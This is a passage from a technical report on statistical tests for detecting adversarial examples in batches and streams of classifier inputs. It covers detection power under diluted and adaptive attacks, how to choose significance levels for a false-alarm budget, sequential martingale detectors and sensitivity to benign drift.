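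| Test | 100% adversarial | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8% | 62.0% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| MMD-DUAL | 100% | 99.0% | 80.6% | 27.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| PCD | 99.6% | 95.2% | 35.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% | 6.0% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 3.8% |

USAD detected every batch made up of ten attacks, but only 35% of batches that mixed ten attacks with 40 clean images (20% contamination).

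VD held up much better than PCD, as one would expect if the attack increases the spread of the features. It also did better than USAD, which combines the two. At 20% contamination, PCD added mostly noise, and including it cut the power from 77.8% to 35.0%.

The published results for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE look swapped. In this experiment, MMDAgg detected 100% of fully adversarial batches and MMD-FUSE detected 90.8%, but in the earlier experiment they detected 91.2% and 100%, respectively. Either way, both tests detected fewer than 10% of batches when 20% of the inputs were adversarial.

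Zhou and colleagues then tried lower contamination and larger batches. They used 100 reference images and a stronger PGD attack with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The table shows how often USAD flagged the batch.

| Contamination fraction | m = 50 | m = 100 | m = 200 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
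| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% (no attack) | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| *Effective sample size N* | *33* | *50* | *67* | *83* | *91* |

At m = 50, 1% contamination is half an image. The program rounded this down to zero, so those batches contained no attacks and the entry is a false-alarm rate, not a power. The program also rounded 5% contamination down from 2.5 images to two, so that entry is for 4% contamination.

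Larger batches raised the test's power a great deal at 10% contamination. At 5%, power stayed below 40% even with 1,000 images, and at 1% the test flagged attacked batches only slightly more often than clean ones. The strongest competing method, MMD-DUAL, reached a power of 57.8% with 1,000 images at 10% contamination, but its power never exceeded 14.4% at 5% contamination.

Small differences between entries mean little. Zhou and colleagues report 500 tests per entry, but several of USAD's rates, such as 83.9%, are not multiples of 1/500, so it is unclear how many tests produced them.

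The effective sample size explains most of the pattern. Because VD squares a difference, a rough model is a two-sided test on an average, with

power ≈ Φ(cη√N − 1.96) + Φ(−cη√N − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Choosing c = 4.06 matches the first entry, 65.0%. For batches of 1,000, the model then predicts a power of 97%, 49%, 12% and 7% at the four levels of contamination. The measured rates were 96.1%, 39.6%, 11.1% and 6.7%.

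According to this model, power stays low in the 5% row because the reference set is too small. To reach 90% power at 5% contamination, the reference set and the batch would each need roughly 500 to 700 images. At 1% contamination, each would need roughly 13,000 to 17,000. The lower figures use c = 4.06, and the higher ones use the value of c that matches the measured 39.6%. These are extrapolations for a fairly strong attack, and detecting a weaker one would take more images. Larger batches also make the test more sensitive to harmless changes in clean traffic.

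Zhang and colleagues encountered the same difficulty with DDAD, which sends flagged batches through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attack, before classifying them. Under an attack designed against the whole defence, including the MMD test, accuracy with batches of 100 fell from over 90% to about 80% as the contamination rose to around 30%. They attribute the drop to the test often passing lightly contaminated batches as clean. They report accuracy instead of alarm rates, so the test's power at each contamination level is unknown.

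### Power against attacks that target the test

The attacks in the tables of USAD's power above were not designed to evade the detector. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, aiming a version of it at each test. They again used a limit of 4 brightness levels and fully adversarial batches.

| Test | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 40 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 54.6% | 61.4% |
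| PCD | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD caught every batch of ten under the ordinary attack, but its power fell to 18.6% under the adaptive attack. PCD lost far less power. VD is therefore the best of the three against diluted ordinary attacks but the worst against adaptive ones. This is a good reason to keep PCD in the combination, even though including it lowers power on diluted batches.

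USAD had a power of 81.8% at m = 10 and 100% at m = 30. Against the stronger adaptive attack described earlier, which the per-input detector PFD missed completely, USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50, and PCD flagged 41.5%.

In the second result, the power was less than half of USAD's earlier 100%, even though the batches were larger and the classifier and images were of the same kind. The 100% therefore describes USAD's performance against one particular attack. An attacker who knows the test can choose the stronger attack, so an operator should plan around the lower figure and treat even that as optimistic, since an even stronger attack may exist.

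Zhou and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can reduce power in small batches, but that the test separates attacks from clean inputs as batches grow. The first experiment is consistent with this. The second used only one batch size, so it can't show whether larger batches help. By the rough model above, raising the power from 44.8% to 90% would take about three times the effective sample size if the attacker did not respond. The sample-size rule also requires Δ to stay above zero. If an attack removes nearly all of the difference the statistics measure, collecting more inputs won't help.

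Zhou and colleagues' two adaptive experiments used attacked batches with no clean inputs. Combining evasion with dilution would presumably reduce the test's power further, since evasion lowers Δ, dilution lowers η, and both weaken the same signal.

### Waiting for the batch to fill

The time needed to fill a batch is its size, m, divided by the arrival rate. The table compares the usual batch size of 50 with the sizes that the average-score test needs for 10% and 1% contamination at α = 5%.

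| Traffic | 50 inputs | 860 inputs | 86,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per second | 0.05 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 per second | 5 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 1 per second | 50 seconds | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| 1 per minute | 50 minutes | 14 hours | 60 days |

The time needed to fill a batch depends on the rate of the traffic being tested. If an operator gives each account its own batch and an account sends 20 inputs a day, a batch of 50 takes two and a half days to fill, even on a busy service.

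At high rates, computation becomes the bottleneck. At 1,000 images a second, 20 batches of 50 arrive every second. Zhou and colleagues measured USAD at 0.13 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10 images and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet photographs, so keeping up would take three processors for CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNet. VD takes about 0.016 seconds per batch, so one processor would be enough. Larger batches do not remove most of this computation, because PCD runs 200 noisy copies of every image through the classifier whatever the batch size.

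Some inputs, such as video frames, arrive in natural batches. Zhou and colleagues tested 40-frame clips from videos in two classes of action and caught 81.5% of the attacked ones, with no false alarms on clean clips. A 40-frame clip lasts only 1.6 seconds at 25 frames a second. However, they compared each clip with clean frames from the same class, and an operator screening unknown videos would not have such closely matched frames. Also, frames from one clip resemble each other too much to be exchangeable with frames from many other clips.

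The operator also has to decide whether the system should hold its answers until the batch has been tested. If it does, the first input in each batch waits for the whole batch to fill, and the average input waits about half that time. That may be acceptable for a batch of 50 at ten inputs a second, but not for a batch of 860 at one a second. If the system answers immediately, at 10% contamination it will have processed 86 attacks before a test on 860 inputs runs. A compromise is to hold only requests whose effects are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

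Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators use smaller batches when traffic is slow. The threshold must then change with the batch size, because the average scores of smaller batches vary more by chance. For example, a threshold that gives the average-score test a 5% false-alarm rate on batches of 100 gives a 12% rate on batches of 50 and a 30% rate on batches of ten.

This may explain why accuracy on clean images in Zhang and colleagues' experiments became stable only when batches exceeded 100 images. DDAD compares its MMD statistic with a fixed threshold chosen on validation data. A clean batch whose statistic exceeds the threshold goes through the denoiser, which harms clean images. Denoising every image lowered clean accuracy from 94.16% to 85.07%. A permutation test avoids this problem by calculating a new threshold for each batch size. Even with this test, the rule for closing a batch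 early should depend only on elapsed time or the number of inputs, because stopping when the scores look suspicious would raise the false-alarm rate.

A test on a larger batch has more power, but it can raise an alarm only when the batch is full, so the largest batch isn't always the quickest to detect an attack. A fair comparison of batch sizes keeps the number of false alarms per clean input constant. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 clean inputs, a test on batches of m can use α = m/10,000. With power P, the test takes an average of 1/P batches, or m/P inputs, to raise an alarm after an attack begins. The table gives this delay for the average-score test with a shift of one standard deviation, assuming that the attack starts with a new batch.

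| Batch size | α | Inputs until an alarm, 100% contamination | Inputs until an alarm, 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 19 | about 3,600 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50 | about 1,600 |
| 400 | 4% | 400 | about 670 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Batches of ten detect a concentrated attack fastest but are slow against a diluted one. Batches of 400 are the fastest of the four sizes against the diluted attack, even though each test has a power of only about 60%. Batches of 1,000 have a power of 97% but would take longer on average to detect it.

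The operator does not control how diluted an attack will be, so no single size is best. Running two sizes on the same traffic takes little extra computation when both use the same scores. If batches of 10 and 400 each get half of the false-alarm allowance, the small batches catch the concentrated attack after about 22 inputs on average, and the large ones catch the diluted attack after about 840.

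## Choosing a significance level for a running system

Nearly all the published power figures for batch tests above use α = 5%. This convention makes results easy to compare, but it is a poor guide for a running system, where the right level depends on how many tests the system runs and how many false alarms the staff can investigate.

### Working back from an alarm budget

A service that receives a million inputs a day and tests them in batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests a day. If nearly all the batches are clean, α = 5% allows about 1,000 false alarms a day and α = 0.1% allows about 20. The operator can choose α by dividing the number of false alarms the staff can handle in a given period by the number of tests run in that period. Ten false alarms a day gives α = 0.05%, and one a week gives about 0.0007%.

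The significance level also determines how much staff can trust an alarm. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 batches tested each day contain an attack, and the test catches them all. By the base-rate formula, about 2% of alarms are real at α = 5%, and about half at α = 0.1%.

A stricter test also misses more attacks. The next table shows how the power of an average-score test falls from 90% as α is lowered from 5% with the batch size fixed.

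| α | False alarms a day | Power | Attacked batches caught, of 20 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 999 | 90% | 18 | 2% |
| 1% | 200 | 73% | 15 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 43% | 9 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 21% | 4 | 68% |

Published power figures therefore do not apply at stricter significance levels. At α = 5%, USAD caught 65% of batches of 50 when 10% of the inputs were adversarial. It would catch only about 17% at α = 0.1%, according to the rough model used earlier for that experiment.

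### How many permutations a strict level needs

A permutation test with R reshuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(R + 1). Zhou and colleagues used 100 reshuffles per test in their main experiments, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 1%. That is low enough for α = 5%, but at α = 0.1% the test would never raise an alarm. A test at that level needs at least 999 reshuffles.

Some software avoids the problem incorrectly by leaving the "+1" out of the numerator and denominator. The p-value is then the number of reshuffles that match or beat the real division, divided by R, and it can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many packages do this and that it often raises the false-alarm rate. With 100 reshuffles, a clean batch beats all of them about once in 101 tests. If the software gives those tests p = 0, the false-alarm rate stays at about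 1% even when α is set lower. At α = 0.1%, that means about 200 false alarms a day instead of 20.

With 999 reshuffles, the test result still depends a good deal on which ones the program draws. Suppose a batch would have a p-value of 0.05% if the program could try every possible division. It should raise an alarm at α = 0.1%, but it does so only if its test statistic is higher than in all 999 reshuffles, which happens about 61% of the time. With 9,999 reshuffles, up to nine can match or exceed its statistic, and the batch raises an alarm about 97% of the time.

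Most of the 20,000 daily tests can stop before running all their reshuffles, which saves a lot of computation. At α = 0.1% with 999 reshuffles, the program can stop as soon as one reshuffle matches or beats the real division, because that rules out an alarm. Stopping there doesn't change any verdict, and a clean batch needs only about seven reshuffles on average. With 9,999 reshuffles, the program can stop at the tenth such reshuffle, and a clean batch needs about 79 on average.

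### Correcting for many tests

At α = 0.1%, a day with 20,000 clean batches will almost certainly produce some false alarms. If even one is unacceptable, for instance because it shuts the service down, the operator can limit the probability of any false alarm in a day. The Bonferroni correction divides that limit by the number of tests. A 5% limit per day gives α = 0.05/20,000, or 0.00025% per test.

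At this level, the test in the table above, which has 90% power at α = 5%, would detect only 5% of attacked batches. Restoring 90% power would require batches about four times as large, and the permutation test would need at least 399,999 reshuffles.

A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, to a chosen level q. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the day's T p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/T, and flags the k batches with the lowest p-values. Suppose 20 attacked batches all have tiny p-values and the other 19,980 are clean. The procedure flags about 40 batches with q = 50%, a cut-off of about 0.1%, and about 22 with q = 10%, a cut-off of about 0.01%. The cut-off adapts to the number of attacks, so the operator does not have to guess the base rate. On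 a day without attacks, every alarm is false, so the procedure limits the probability of raising any alarm to q.

This method needs all the p-values before it can raise any alarms, so a daily run raises them at the end of the day. The p-values also depend on one another when they are computed from the same clean data. Bates and colleagues proved that the method tolerates this dependence for single inputs. Their proof also applies to batches if each batch has a single score and the calibration set consists of clean batches, but it does not cover permutation tests that reuse a reference set.

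### Reusing one reference set

A permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α only on average over reference sets. A running system usually compares thousands of batches with the same reference set, so its long-run false-alarm rate can stay above or below α.

The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the batch size to the size of the reference set. The next table gives the expected number of false alarms a day for a one-sided test on average scores, with 20,000 clean batches of 50 inputs and α = 0.1%.

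| Reference inputs | Luckiest set in 20 | Typical set | Unluckiest set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost none | 2 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 15 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 20 | 29 |

Each row averages about 20 over all reference sets, as guaranteed. A reference set that gives a false-alarm rate far below α is also a problem, because it lowers power.

An operator can instead treat whole clean batches as calibration items, keeping the reference set fixed and computing the test statistic for each of many separate batches. The Neyman–Pearson rule then sets the threshold as it does for the scores of single inputs. A false-alarm limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 clean batches. With batches of 50, that is 149,750 clean inputs in addition to the reference set. Wan and Yang's 50,000 calibration images would make 1,000 such batches, enough for a limit of about 0.3%.

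With 2,995 clean batches, the average false-alarm rate is 0.033%, or about seven alarms a day. With 20,000, the rule sets the threshold so that 12 batches exceed it, and the average rises to about 13 alarms a day, which uses more of the false-alarm budget.

This method needs no reshuffling once the system is running. It also works on batches of consecutive frames from one camera, which break the permutation test's assumption that inputs are exchangeable. The Neyman–Pearson rule only requires the batches to be independent draws from the same distribution, so frames within a batch can resemble each other as long as the calibration batches are formed the same way as the live ones.

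### Overlapping windows and repeated looks

A sliding window avoids splitting an attack between two batches, and it can raise an alarm without waiting for a new batch to fill. But if a window of 50 moves forward one input at a time, a million inputs a day produce a million tests, and at α = 0.1%, about 1,000 of them cross the threshold by chance.

Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 inputs, so these crossings come in clumps, and staff would probably treat each clump as one alarm. For a test based on average scores, a standard approximation gives roughly 150 clumps a day, compared with 20 false alarms from separate batches. To get back to 20, the operator would have to lower α to about 0.01% per window. A Bonferroni correction would lower α much more than necessary, because it would count a million tests even though neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

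*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses simulation to set thresholds for overlapping windows of W inputs.

1. Set aside 2W − 1 random inputs from the clean data to act as a short stream, and use the rest as the reference set.
2. Slide the window along this stream and compute the statistic at every position.
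3. Repeat with many random splits. Choose the first threshold so that a share α of the streams exceeds it.
4. Discard those streams, choose the next threshold from the survivors in the same way, and continue to the end of the stream. The last threshold then applies for as long as the system runs.

Discarding streams matters because when one window passes the test, the next is more likely to pass too. A threshold that ignores this gives fewer false alarms than intended after the first test, and less power. In simulations with windows of 25 inputs and 1,000 reference inputs, Cobb and colleagues aimed for an average of 128 to 1,024 steps before a false alarm and came within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods were typically off by 15% to 25%. On scans of tissue samples, with a target of 5,000 steps, the detector averaged 4,949 steps before an alarm when nothing had changed and 53 when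 the scans came from a different hospital.

Repeating a test as data accumulate, until one result is significant, also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after every 50 inputs, each time on all the inputs received so far. If the inputs are clean, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten tests and 32% after 50 tests. It approaches 100% if the operator never stops. The p-value from an ordinary test is valid only if the timing of the test did not depend on the results.

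### Tests that stay valid at every moment

Statisticians have developed tests that an operator can check after every input and stop at any time. They can be understood as a betting game in which a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the stream is clean. Each bet multiplies the wealth by a factor that is never negative and that averages 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The bettor may use everything seen so far to choose each bet, but must choose it before seeing the next input. Under the null hypothesis, the wealth is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its current value.

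The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, by Ville's inequality (1939).

- Suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Because every bet is fair, the average wealth at any later time is still 1.
- Let h be the probability of having reached 1/α by that time. Those cases alone contribute at least h × 1/α to the average, and no case contributes less than zero.
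- So h/α is at most 1, and h is at most α. This holds however long the game runs.

To see how evidence builds up, suppose each test gives a p-value p that, on clean data, is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. The factor 1/(2√p) then averages 1 on clean data. It is 5 when p = 0.01 and 0.5 when p = 1. The following run has two ordinary results before an attack begins.

| Test | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
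|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 10 | 98 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 98 |
| 7 | 0.0016 | 12.5 | 1,221 |

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20 and the alarm comes at the fifth test. With α = 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 and the alarm comes at the seventh. None of the seven p-values was low enough to raise an alarm at 0.1% on its own.

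*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) compares a reference set with a query batch through such a game. Each round takes one new reference input x and one new query y, and the factor is 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)). The function g takes values between −1/2 and 1/2, and λ sets the size of the bet. If x and y come from the same distribution, g(x) − g(y) averages zero, so the bet is fair. The program learns g from earlier rounds, looking for the function whose averages differ most between the two streams, as MMD does. The test needs no permutations and takes fewer rounds when the difference is easier to detect. But it uses a new reference input for every query, so a fixed reference set eventually runs out.

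Conformal test martingales need only one stream. They are built by betting on conformal p-values, and their guarantee requires these p-values to be independent as well as uniform. P-values that share one fixed calibration set are not independent. Ranking each new score among all the scores so far, including those from earlier queries, and breaking ties at random makes the p-values exactly independent and uniform if the whole stream is exchangeable.

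In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested this on a stream that switched from white wines to red ones. They raised an alarm when the wealth reached 100, which limits the probability of ever raising a false one to 1%. The delay depended heavily on the score. The alarm came after a median of 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training example, and 720 when it was the size of one model's prediction errors. In some runs the wealth stopped growing because the red wines had joined the comparison group and no longer looked unusual. A long attack that did not trigger an alarm early could go undetected for the same reason.

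*WATCH* (2025) uses conformal martingales to monitor deployed AI models, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* includes three ready-made versions with configurable alarms. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change in the data can leave the p-values uniform, so that no martingale built on them can detect it, even when the score is based on full knowledge of the clean distribution. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) concerns models that keep adapting to their inputs while a martingale monitors them. The test assumes that the scores are exchangeable, but the adapting model produces those scores, so the assumption can fail without any attack.

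### A lifetime limit or an average time between false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm over the system's whole life. With ordinary batch tests at α = 0.1%, by contrast, independent clean batches produce a false alarm once per 1,000 tests on average, and a false alarm is eventually certain. The average number of tests before a false alarm is called the average run length.

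Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no detector can have both a lifetime limit and a finite average run length. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is 5%, then 95% of clean streams never raise one, so the average run length is infinite. They recommend a lifetime limit when a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and an average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable. For example, a lifetime limit suits a detector that triggers an automatic shutdown, and an average run length suits one that adds alerts to a queue for analysts.

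A lifetime limit makes late attacks hard to detect. On clean data, the bets in the worked run are fair on average, but only because wealth grows greatly in a few rare streams. In a typical stream it shrinks, reaching around 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 clean tests. The seven results in the table would then raise it only to about 10⁻⁸¹.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new bet with a stake of 1 at every test and adding up the wealth from all the bets. If f is the latest factor, the total changes from R to (R + 1)f. On the seven results in the table, the total reaches about 5,200, and an earlier clean period could only make it higher. Because the procedure adds one unit of stake at each test and the bets are fair, the average total when the alarm sounds equals the average number of tests so far. An alarm threshold of A therefore gives an average run length of at least A.

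*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises this construction to many kinds of data, including dependent data. An e-detector is any non-negative statistic whose expected value at any stopping time on a clean stream is at most the expected number of observations up to that time.

An alarm budget is therefore simple to convert into a threshold, A. With 20,000 tests a day, A = 1,000 allows about 20 false alarms a day, A = 20,000 allows one a day, and A = 600,000 allows one a month. A long average run length alone does not rule out early false alarms. A detector that raised a false alarm on its first test half the time and otherwise ran for two million tests would have an average run length of about a million. E-detectors prevent this because the probability of a false alarm within the first m tests is at most m/A. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change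 detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) proves this bound for its versions of e-detectors. With A = 600,000, the probability of a false alarm on the first day is at most 3.3%.

Restarting also helps under a lifetime limit. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the starting times weights that sum to at most 1, so the total still obeys Ville's inequality. They prove that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to how long the stream was clean before the change, while the delay of their method grows only with the logarithm of that time. In a simulation where the data shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, their method was about 350 times faster for the changes that came latest in the stream.

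For a target average run length of A, their delay approaches log A divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart. For a shift of 1.2 standard deviations the divergence is 0.72, so allowing one false alarm per 20,000 tests would give a delay of about 14 tests. This is a limiting value, and delays in practice will be longer. The lifetime guarantee lengthens the delay further. In one of Saha and Ramdas's examples, which concerns shifts in an average, the added delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The guarantee also leaves some chance that the detector never reacts.

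Researchers used martingales to detect adversarial examples well before these results. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, protected the emergency brake of a simulated car. The attack altered camera images so that a network overestimated the distance to a stopped car. For each frame, a generative model drew several reconstructions of the image, and a martingale combined their p-values. The detector then added up the logarithms of the martingale values over time, subtracting a fixed amount at each frame and keeping the total at or above zero. It raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. With six settings, Cai and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100 normal runs and no misses in 100 attacked ones, with average delays of one to nine frames at 20 frames a second.

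Ville's inequality does not bound this detector's false-alarm rate. The team tuned the threshold on data instead of setting it at 1/α, and their p-values lack the "+1", so they can be zero and make the wealth infinite. All the reconstructions also come from the same image, so a clean but unusual frame can make all their p-values small together. The evidence on false alarms therefore comes from the 100 normal runs, which are compatible with a rate of up to 3% per run. If every run lasted about seven seconds, like the one the team describes in detail, a 3% rate would mean about one false alarm for every four minutes of driving.

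## Keeping the guarantee when clean traffic changes

The guarantees for single inputs and for batches both assume that new clean inputs are exchangeable with the stored ones, so neither applies once clean traffic changes. A change in clean traffic that is unrelated to an attack is called a benign shift. Batch tests are especially vulnerable to benign shifts, because even a harmless change is a real difference between the stored inputs and the new batch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD depends on a reference set that represents the traffic it will be used on.

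### Common breaks and their symptoms

| What goes wrong | Per-input detector | Batch test |
|---|---|---|
| New cameras or users | Alarm rate changes for the new sources only | Repeated alarms on batches from those sources |
| Changed class mix | Overall alarm rate moves but stays steady within each class | Alarms on batches with the new mix |
| Near-duplicates arriving together | Same average rate, but alarms come in clumps | Many more false alarms |
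| Stale reference set | Slow rise or fall across all traffic | The same, but sooner and steeper |
| Attacks in the reference set | Fewer alarms, true and false | Missed attacks, and sometimes false alarms too |

A change in the class mix can break the false-alarm guarantee even when no individual input is unusual. Suppose clean photographs of dogs score half a standard deviation higher on average than other clean photographs. If the share of dogs rises from 20% to 40%, the average clean score rises by 0.1 standard deviations.

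Near-duplicates don't change the distribution of single scores, but they make batch averages vary more. If a batch of 50 consists of ten images that each appear five times, it contains only ten independent scores. A test on the average score with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% then flags about 23% of clean batches.

Attacks in the stored data mainly make later attacks harder to detect. Suppose a calibration set of 10,000 inputs includes 100 attacks with very high scores. At α = 1%, a new input raises an alarm only if it scores above at least one of those 100 attacks, so the detector misses most attacks of the same kind. In a batch test, a statistic that responds to differences in either direction, such as MMD, can also flag clean batches because they lack the attacks in the reference set.

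### Why large batches are more sensitive to drift

Suppose clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean drifts upward by δ. The average of m independent scores moves by δ√m of its own standard deviations, so the false-alarm rate of the average-score test becomes

1 − Φ(z_α − δ√m),

with z_α and Φ as before. The table gives the rates after a drift of 0.1 standard deviations, with m = 1 for a per-input detector.

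| Inputs per verdict | Nominal rate 5% | Nominal rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.14% |
| 50 | 17% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 64% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 53% |

A drift in clean traffic that barely affects a per-input detector makes a test on batches of 1,000 inputs nearly useless, and a stricter significance level does not solve the problem. A million clean inputs a day make 1,000 batches, so at α = 0.1% the test should raise one false alarm a day on average, but after the drift it raises about 530.

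A large batch makes small shifts in the average score detectable, whether they come from a diluted attack or from drift. If 10% of a batch is adversarial and each attack raises the score by one standard deviation, the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations. The drift raises it by the same amount, so the test can't distinguish the two. A batch of about 860 inputs, which gives 90% power against the attack, also gives a 90% false-alarm rate after the drift.

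A small reference set limits both effects. With 100 reference inputs and batches of 1,000, the effective sample size is 91, and the drift raises the false-alarm rate to about 24% instead of 94%. Drift in the other direction lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power of a one-sided test.

### A bound for single inputs but not for batches

For single inputs, there is a limit on how much harm a change can do. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. If TV is the distance between old and new clean inputs, then

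false-alarm rate after the change ≤ α + TV.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof for conformal prediction, which carries over to detectors:

- Fix a calibration set. The detector then flags a fixed set of possible inputs.
- By the definition of TV, the new clean distribution gives that set at most TV more probability than the old one did.
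- Averaging over calibration sets, the old probability is at most α, so the new one is at most α + TV.

The same bound appears in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns models that change the data they later receive.

For the drift of 0.1 standard deviations, TV is about 4%, so at α = 5% the bound is 9%, while the actual rate is 6%. The bound is much less useful at strict levels. At α = 0.1% it allows a rate of 4.1%, although the actual rate is 0.14%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out this weakness of additive bounds. It also shows that the guarantee depends on the distance between the scores, which can be far smaller than the distance between the inputs. For example, a new camera does not weaken the guarantee if it changes only features that don't affect the score.

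Correia and Louizos note that estimating TV is impractical without knowing the two probability densities, so an operator can rarely calculate the bound. It is mainly useful for showing that a small change in clean traffic has a small effect on a per-input detector.

For batch tests, the relevant distance is between whole batches, and it grows with the batch size m. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, shows that this distance is at most m × TV for independent inputs, so the false-alarm rate is at most α + m × TV. With TV at 4% and m = 50, this limit on the false-alarm rate exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee. The distance may grow more slowly than m × TV, but Kontorovich proves that it grows at least in proportion to √m × TV until it levels off.

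No limit below 100% can hold for every batch test and every m. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, show that the distance between batches is at least

1 − exp(−mr/2),

where r is the average of ((p − q)/(p + q))², p and q are the old and new probability densities, and half the inputs in the average come from each distribution. If the distributions differ at all, r is above zero and the distance approaches 100% as m grows. Some test must then accept nearly all old clean batches and flag nearly all new ones. For the drift of 0.1 standard deviations, r is about 0.0025, which puts the distance at 71% or more for batches of 1,000 and 99.8% or more for batches of 5,000.

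Some tests are less sensitive. If a change in clean traffic doesn't affect the test statistic, the false-alarm rate stays the same, and a small fixed reference set limits how much the rate can rise, as described above. But the operator has to know in advance which changes will be harmless.

### A benign shift in practice: CIFAR-10.1

Zhou and colleagues measured how a mild benign shift affects the two statistics in USAD. They took reference images from CIFAR-10 and clean query images from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set designed to resemble it. They used 30 reference sets of 100 images and tested 100 batches of 50 against each. For comparison, they tested batches of PGD attacks that changed pixels by at most 4 brightness levels.

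| Statistic | False alarms on CIFAR-10.1, nominal 5% | Attacked batches caught | Attacked batches caught after resetting the threshold for 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |
| VD | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |

The shift raised VD's false-alarm rate to nearly twice its nominal level. Raising the threshold removed most of these false alarms with almost no loss of power, because these attacks changed both statistics far more than the shift did.

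The reset used examples of the same shift it was meant to tolerate, so the 1% rate is not guaranteed for a different camera or a new group of users. The attack was also easy to detect because every image in the batch was adversarial. A weaker attack, or a batch with fewer adversarial images, would be harder to distinguish from the shift.

The false-alarm rates are modest partly because the samples are small. The rough model used earlier for power, fitted to VD's rate of 9.75%, predicts that a test with 500 reference images and batches of 500 would flag about 40% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches. By the earlier extrapolation, detecting 5% contamination with 90% power takes samples of roughly that size.

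### Testing for closeness instead of equality

A more systematic remedy is to change the null hypothesis. In a closeness test, the null hypothesis is that the distance between two distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the operator chooses, so differences within that tolerance are not grounds for an alarm. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test for images and other complex data. The paper shares several authors with USAD.

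Their distance is called NAMMD, for norm-adaptive maximum mean discrepancy:

NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − S_reference − S_query),

where each S is the average similarity between two different inputs from the same group and K is the kernel's highest value, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. For the seven scores in the earlier example, NAMMD is 1.15 / (4 − 0.881 − 0.925), or about 0.52. Two pairs of groups can have the same MMD although one pair is easier to tell apart because its groups are tighter. The denominator corrects for this by giving tighter groups a higher value. NAMMD always lies between 0 and 1.

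To run the test:

1. Find two clean data sets whose difference is acceptable, such as images from an old camera and an approved new one. Their NAMMD is the tolerance ε.
2. Compute NAMMD between the reference set and the query batch, here both of size m.
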